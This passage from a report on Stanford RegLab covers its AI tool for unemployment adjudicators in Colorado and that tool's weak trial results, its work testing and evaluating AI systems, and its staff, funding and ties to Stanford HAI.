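RegLab also searched 500 million words of law from all 50 states. It found more reporting requirements in Democratic-leaning states, but the difference between the parties was small compared with the total. The lab published the results with a model law under which reporting requirements would expire unless lawmakers renewed them, so someone would have to defend a report to keep it.

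### Unemployment claims in Colorado

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the share of unemployment benefits that states paid on time fell from 90% to 52%. The Department of Labor wanted to know whether AI could help, and by early 2024 it was building a prototype with Colorado and RegLab, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Labor Department experiments with AI in unemployment systems* (2024). Zeichner, Perez and colleagues (2024) announced the project in *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Adjudicator Assistance (AIAA)* and explained that the department led it. Colorado was a suitable site because it had its own secure computing system and was willing to lend staff for an experiment.

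An unemployment adjudicator decides whether a worker earned enough to qualify and lost the job through no fault of their own. If the worker and the employer disagree, the adjudicator sends them follow-up questions, and the exchange can take weeks. RegLab's researchers watched adjudicators at work and saw that many kept their own lists of questions, which they copied and edited for each claim.

In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe the tool they built to help adjudicators write questions. One language model suggests topics to ask about, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator chooses among them or types an instruction, and a second model drafts the questions. The adjudicator can then edit, delete or add questions.

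Both models are versions of Llama 3 8B, an open model small enough to run on Colorado's system, so claimants' data never had to leave it. To train the drafting model, the researchers needed instructions paired with good questions. They had questions that experienced adjudicators had written for past claims, but no instructions, so they had larger models write an instruction that could have led to each set of questions. They then trained the drafting model on 46,000 examples.

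Eight adjudicators tested the tool on 200 old claims from people who had quit their jobs. They alternated between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, starting in a randomly chosen condition. The researchers assigned each claim to four adjudicators, two in each condition, to compare responses to the same facts. The adjudicators produced 788 responses. Six experienced reviewers from the state agency then compared the questionnaires in pairs without knowing who or what had written them.

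All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved them an average of only four seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the reviewers did not clearly prefer the questionnaires written with it. The tool helped with claims that were already quick, but on complex ones, editing used up the time it saved. Questionnaires also grew from an average of 3.8 questions to 4.3, which gives claimants and employers more to answer without a measured gain in quality.

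Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questionnaires the state had originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the originals in 31%. Magesh and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but it comes from only 90 comparisons, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. More importantly, the control group, adjudicators working without AI during the trial, also beat the original questionnaires, by 56% to 26%, so the model's lead over the originals does not show that the tool helped. These adjudicators may have been better than average, had more time than usual or taken more care because they knew researchers were watching.

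The paper suggests that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions. That is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' preference for what the trial's adjudicators wrote on their own over what the model wrote on its own.

The most favorable finding is that the tool might make adjudicators more consistent. Two adjudicators said it often helped them think of new topics. Reviewers rated these two adjudicators' unaided work below their colleagues', and the gap disappeared with the tool. Magesh and colleagues take this as a sign that AI could help less experienced staff. But the evidence comes from two people, and the researchers grouped adjudicators by their survey answers, not their experience. They also did not follow claims through to a decision, so they could not tell whether better questions reduced delays or errors.

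In June 2026 the project won an AI in Action Award from the Center for Civic Futures, a nonprofit that promotes responsible AI in government. The center praised the team for running a randomized trial and publishing the findings. That praise is deserved, but the publicity was less open about the results than the paper. Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool* describes the trial without giving its results. *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*, from Arnold Ventures, one of the project's funders, refers to "a tool that speeds up unemployment decisions", although the trial found no such effect.

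Magesh and colleagues suggested that AI might be more useful when people first apply, because it could point out missing information before an adjudicator has to ask for it. RegLab's next project, announced in October 2026, is at that earlier stage. The lab plans to build and test a tool with Colorado and Maryland to simplify enrollment for unemployment insurance. The Labor Department had led the earlier project, but RegLab named no federal partner in announcing this one.

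### Testing and governing AI itself

RegLab has also helped test AI systems built by others. Cybench (2024) is a benchmark that measures how well AI agents solve problems from hacking competitions. Its 2025 successor uses 25 real software systems and 40 bug bounties, which are rewards organizations pay people for finding security flaws. The bounties cover nine of the ten categories on a standard list of security risks.

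In June 2025, Ho and other members of the lab contributed to a report by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which the state's policymakers could use as a framework for regulating the most advanced AI systems. The same month, the lab published a brief on adverse event reporting, in which people report harm from AI systems already in use. Ho and colleagues had said in 2023 that the government lacked information about AI risks, and such reports would provide some of it.

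In September 2026, California named RegLab the independent evaluator of AskCA, an AI assistant that helps residents find state and local services. RegLab will design and run tests of the assistant's effectiveness and reliability, but had announced no results by late November. The lab is more independent in this role than it was in Colorado, where it evaluated its own tool, although it also works with California on other projects. In a brief that November, RegLab and HAI set out how agencies should evaluate AI tools in public services where mistakes can do serious harm.

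Another study, also from November 2026, tracked the rise of AI-written text in four state court systems. Software that detects such text makes mistakes, so a count of flagged documents is hard to interpret without knowing the software's error rate. The researchers built a benchmark from documented cases of AI hallucination in court and used it to calibrate the detectors. Lawyers caught citing invented cases may have edited AI text less than others do, so a detector calibrated on their filings could miss more careful uses of AI.

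## The people, the money and the place between the law school and HAI

### Directors and staff

Ho has been faculty director since 2018, but the senior staff have changed. The first executive director was Christine Tsang, a lawyer who had worked at several startups, including one that applies machine learning to litigation. Yale Ventures' speaker biography, *Christine Tsang*, calls her the "founding Executive Director" but gives no dates. According to Stanford RegLab's *News*, she held the post by April 2024, when she testified to a California Senate committee about lending outside experts to state and local government. Stanford was advertising for a successor by November 2025, so she probably left that year. She later co-founded Caldera, a company that uses AI to speed up government services.

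Stanford University's job advertisement, *Executive Director, Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), Stanford Law School*, describes the executive director as the lab's "chief staff person", who reports to Ho. The duties include hiring, budgeting, managing partnerships, writing grant proposals and finding new sources of money. The expected pay was about $155,000 to $198,000 a year.

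Preeti Hehmeyer took over on March 2, 2026. She came from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, where she ran research partnerships with state and local governments in California. According to Stanford Law School, she had already worked with RegLab on staff exchanges with government and on an AI boot camp for legislative and governor's office staff. Her experience suits RegLab because most of the partners it now announces are state and local.

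Kit Rodolfa joined as research director in April 2023. He had a doctorate in stem cell biology and had been chief data scientist for Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Rodolfa told Stanford RegLab that the lab starts with a partner's problem and then looks for a suitable tool, instead of developing a tool and looking for users. He added that earning a partner's trust takes a lot of time.

In October 2024 the lab announced Elena Eneva, who had led US AI research at the consulting firm Accenture, as "a new Research Director" (Stanford RegLab's *RegLab Welcomes Elena Eneva as Research Director* (2024)). Rodolfa stayed and is now principal research scientist, according to Stanford RegLab's *Kit Rodolfa*, though it is unclear when his title changed.

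Eneva co-founded Data Science for Social Good, a University of Chicago program that trains young data scientists on projects for agencies and nonprofits, and Rodolfa later helped run its summer fellowship. RegLab trains people in much the same way, so its model probably draws on that program as well as on Ho's work in King County.

Below the directors, many of the jobs are short. The main kinds of post, most of which Stanford RegLab's *Work With Us* describes, are:

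- **Research fellows** work full time for at least a year, usually before graduate, law or business school.
- **Data scientists** also work full time for at least a year and provide analysis across the lab's projects.
- **Postdoctoral scholars** develop new methods when a government project needs something that existing tools cannot do.
- **Student fellows and research assistants** work at the lab during their degrees. The lab prefers to give research assistants course credit, but it also has a few paid places.
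- **Policy fellows** contribute experience of government. Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the nonprofit Code for America, is one, and in 2025 she used STARA as an example in arguing for AI in government.

The lab announces a new cohort most years, usually between May and August. The 2026 group included people from computer science, law, mathematics and computational social science.

RegLab gives no headcount on its hiring page. Undated entries in Stanford Law School's staff directory include a senior data scientist, a data scientist and an operations manager as well as Eneva, but the directory may leave out fellows and students.

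### Where former fellows went

Two of the lab's best-known alumni became professors. One is Peter Henderson, who led the Pile of Law project and was a graduate student fellow at RegLab while studying for a law degree and a doctorate in computer science. He is now an assistant professor of computer science and public affairs at Princeton, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Peter Henderson*.

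RegLab was one part of that training. In *Peter Henderson*, a biography written as a student, Henderson names Dan Jurafsky, a Stanford professor who studies language and computing, as doctoral adviser. Henderson also held a fellowship from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and had earlier earned a master's degree at McGill University and worked at Amazon. The connection with Stanford has continued. Princeton was a partner in the Santa Clara County deeds project, and Stanford Law School now lists Henderson as a visiting professor.

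Neel Guha, who led LegalBench, completed a Stanford law degree in 2026 and became an associate professor at Columbia Law School the same year. Guha was a graduate student fellow at RegLab, but the computer scientist Christopher Ré supervised Guha's doctorate. In a personal profile, Guha also lists Ré's research group and HAI's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which studies large general-purpose AI models. HAI provided one of Guha's two graduate fellowships.

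Guha's curriculum vitae gives a rough way to divide the credit. It lists 26 law review, journal and conference papers, of which Ho co-wrote seven and Ré ten. Both counts include LegalBench. Ho's seven include Guha's main work on testing legal AI, so RegLab probably had the most influence on the subject Guha is known for. Much of Guha's technical training came from Ré's group. Guha also wrote papers on private lawsuits and medical AI with other Stanford law professors.

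Lisa Lu left a software engineering job at the ride-hailing company Lyft to become a research fellow and was lead author of the contact-tracing study. Stanford RegLab's page *Lisa Lu* now lists her as a law student fellow.

Other students wrote about the government's own use of AI. Christie Lawrence and Isaac Cui, both law students, listed federal agencies' AI-related duties, such as publishing an inventory of their AI systems, and looked for public evidence of compliance. They found that compliance was patchy and blamed weak leadership and a lack of expertise. The paper won an award at a 2023 conference on AI ethics. Lawrence told Stanford Law School that more agencies published inventories afterward (*RegLab Students Make an Impact with Award-Winning Scholarship on Artificial Intelligence*).

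A second group, Arushi Gupta, Victor Wu and Helen Webley-Brown, studied a conflict that also affected the IRS project. Agencies need data on race to check their programs for bias, but privacy rules discourage them from collecting it. The students suggested that one unit in an agency could link records to test for bias while a separate unit ran the program. All three were RegLab fellows, but Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at HAI, advised them, and Webley-Brown was a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

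Stanford RegLab says in a profile on a funder's website that one of its aims is to "build a new talent pipeline into government". The careers described here lead mostly to universities and law. The hiring page also advertises the doctoral and law programs that accepted former fellows, but does not mention government jobs. Some fellows may join agencies after their degrees, but there is little public evidence of a pipeline into government.

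### Who pays for the lab

RegLab depends mainly on donors. Stanford RegLab's *About* credits "philanthropic contributions" for its work without giving amounts, so its total budget is unknown.

The largest known grant came from Stanford Impact Labs, a program in Stanford's School of Humanities and Sciences that funds social science research in stages. In 2021 it supported RegLab's Guarding Our Water Supply project, a partnership with federal and state environmental agencies. The researchers developed a way to detect manure spreading in satellite images and statistical tests to flag suspicious figures in facilities' self-reported pollution data.

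In November 2023 Stanford Impact Labs committed another $3.5 million over four years, an average of $875,000 a year, which would cover about five salaries at the executive director's level before benefits and other costs. The 2021 grant was for one project, but this money is flexible. Michael Eddy, who directs the program's investments, distinguished between teams that want to expand a single solution and teams, like RegLab, that want to run many projects on a common theme. Flexible money helps the second kind of team because it can pay for the months of preparation before a project exists. If the four years began soon after the announcement, the funding will end in late 2027.

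In 2026 Stanford Law School listed Arnold Ventures, Stanford Impact Labs and HAI as partial funders of the lab's work to modernize government. Stanford Impact Labs and HAI are part of Stanford but also rely on donors. In October 2026 the Public Benefit Innovation Fund, which supports projects that make benefits easier to get, chose RegLab's plan to simplify enrollment in unemployment benefits in Colorado and Maryland.

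Relying on gifts helps a lab that evaluates its partners' programs, because an agency that doesn't pay for an evaluation can't threaten to withhold money if it dislikes the results. The agency can still refuse to share data or to work with the lab again. RegLab may also receive some money from agencies, since its executive director manages contracts as well as grants.

Donors create a different pressure. Stanford Impact Labs expects a return "in outcomes that improve people's lives". That is a reasonable goal, but it gives a lab more reason to report that an agency adopted its tool than that the tool failed. The researchers published disappointing results from the Colorado trial even though Arnold Ventures had helped pay for the work, and the exaggeration appeared in the funder's publicity. This is only one case, but it suggests that the lab's papers are more reliable than announcements about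 them.

Ho also has personal ties to funders and partners. In its profile of RegLab, Stanford Impact Labs lists him as a member of its investment advisory council for 2023–24, the academic year in which it announced the $3.5 million grant. It is unclear whether the council had any say in the grant or whether Ho recused himself. In *About*, Ho also says that he was a senior adviser on responsible AI at the U.S. Department of Labor, which is a partner in RegLab's work on unemployment insurance, and that he sits on a California governor's innovation council. RegLab is now the independent evaluator of California's AskCA assistant.

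These ties help the lab find partners and do not show that its results are biased. But they make it more important to follow Ho and Elias's advice to publish an analysis plan in advance.

Gifts also affect staffing, because research fellows and data scientists can stay beyond their first year only if their performance and the lab's funding allow it. They do much of the work, and may leave before the end of the multi-year partnerships the lab wants.

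### A law school lab and an HAI partner

RegLab is part of Stanford Law School. The school advertised the executive director's job as a law school position, houses the lab's staff in its buildings and has a page for the lab titled *Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab*. RegLab is older than HAI, so HAI cannot have founded it.

The confusion comes partly from HAI's website. Its undated page *Research Centers & Partners* listed RegLab under the heading "HAI Centers and Labs". But HAI used that heading loosely, since it also included the Golub Capital Social Impact Lab, which HAI described as based at Stanford's business school.

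HAI later listed its own centers separately from its partners. A version of its partners page from before May 2026 includes RegLab, the Golub lab and the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which had all been under the old heading (Stanford HAI). Stanford HAI's *Centers & Labs*, the current list of groups that are "a part of the institute", does not include RegLab. Since several groups moved together, HAI was probably reorganizing its categories, not ending a special arrangement with RegLab.

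HAI reclassified RegLab at some point between 2021 and early 2026. The older page must date from 2021 or later because it includes the Center for Research on Foundation Models, which opened that year. Stanford HAI's *2024 HAI Annual Report* (2025) still grouped "additional" centers, labs, partners and collaborators under one heading, which suggests that the distinction remained loose until at least early 2025.

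Ho's posts at HAI add to the confusion. Stanford HAI's *HAI Welcomes New Associate Directors* (2019) announced in December that he and Michele Elam, an English professor, had become faculty associate directors. Ho's task was to build HAI's links with policymakers. The law school's notice calls him "faculty associate director" and other sources "associate director", but both titles refer to the same post.

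He is also a senior fellow at HAI. The law school's profile and Ho's own biography mention only the fellowship, but HAI's current profile still lists him as associate director too, and the law school used that title in its 2026 announcement of the Colorado award. When New York's review of its regulations made the news that July, Stanford HAI credited the AI tools to "HAI Associate Director Dan Ho" and did not name RegLab, so readers could easily conclude that the tools came from HAI.

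HAI contributes to the lab's work, but the amount of money is not public. Some HAI grants to Ho are not RegLab funding. In 2022, for instance, he was one of 13 co-investigators on a large foundation-model project led by the computer scientist Percy Liang, according to Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2023).

RegLab and HAI cooperate most visibly on policy publications. A joint white paper from December 2022 examined how the government was carrying out its AI strategy. Later briefs covered STARA and the reporting of harm from AI. In 2026 HAI published a brief by King, Ho and two others on whether data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, were obeying California's privacy laws. Another brief showed how language models could help find discriminatory provisions in local law. HAI publishes this research for policymakers and benefits from the evidence RegLab gathers by working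 with agencies.

In May 2026 Stanford merged HAI with the Stanford Data Science initiative. The combined institute kept HAI's name and its director, the computer scientist James Landay. Stanford's president called it "the front door for AI at Stanford", according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026). The merger brought together HAI's grant programs, which had awarded $60 million, and Stanford Data Science's Marlowe computing cluster.

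The merger does not appear to have changed RegLab's formal position. The announcement does not mention the lab. HAI now lists several Stanford Data Science centers among its internal centers, including one on causal inference, but it still does not list RegLab. The lab might benefit from closer links with those researchers or from the computing cluster, though it has not announced plans for either. It continued to publish with HAI after the merger, most recently the November 2026 brief on evaluating AI in public services.
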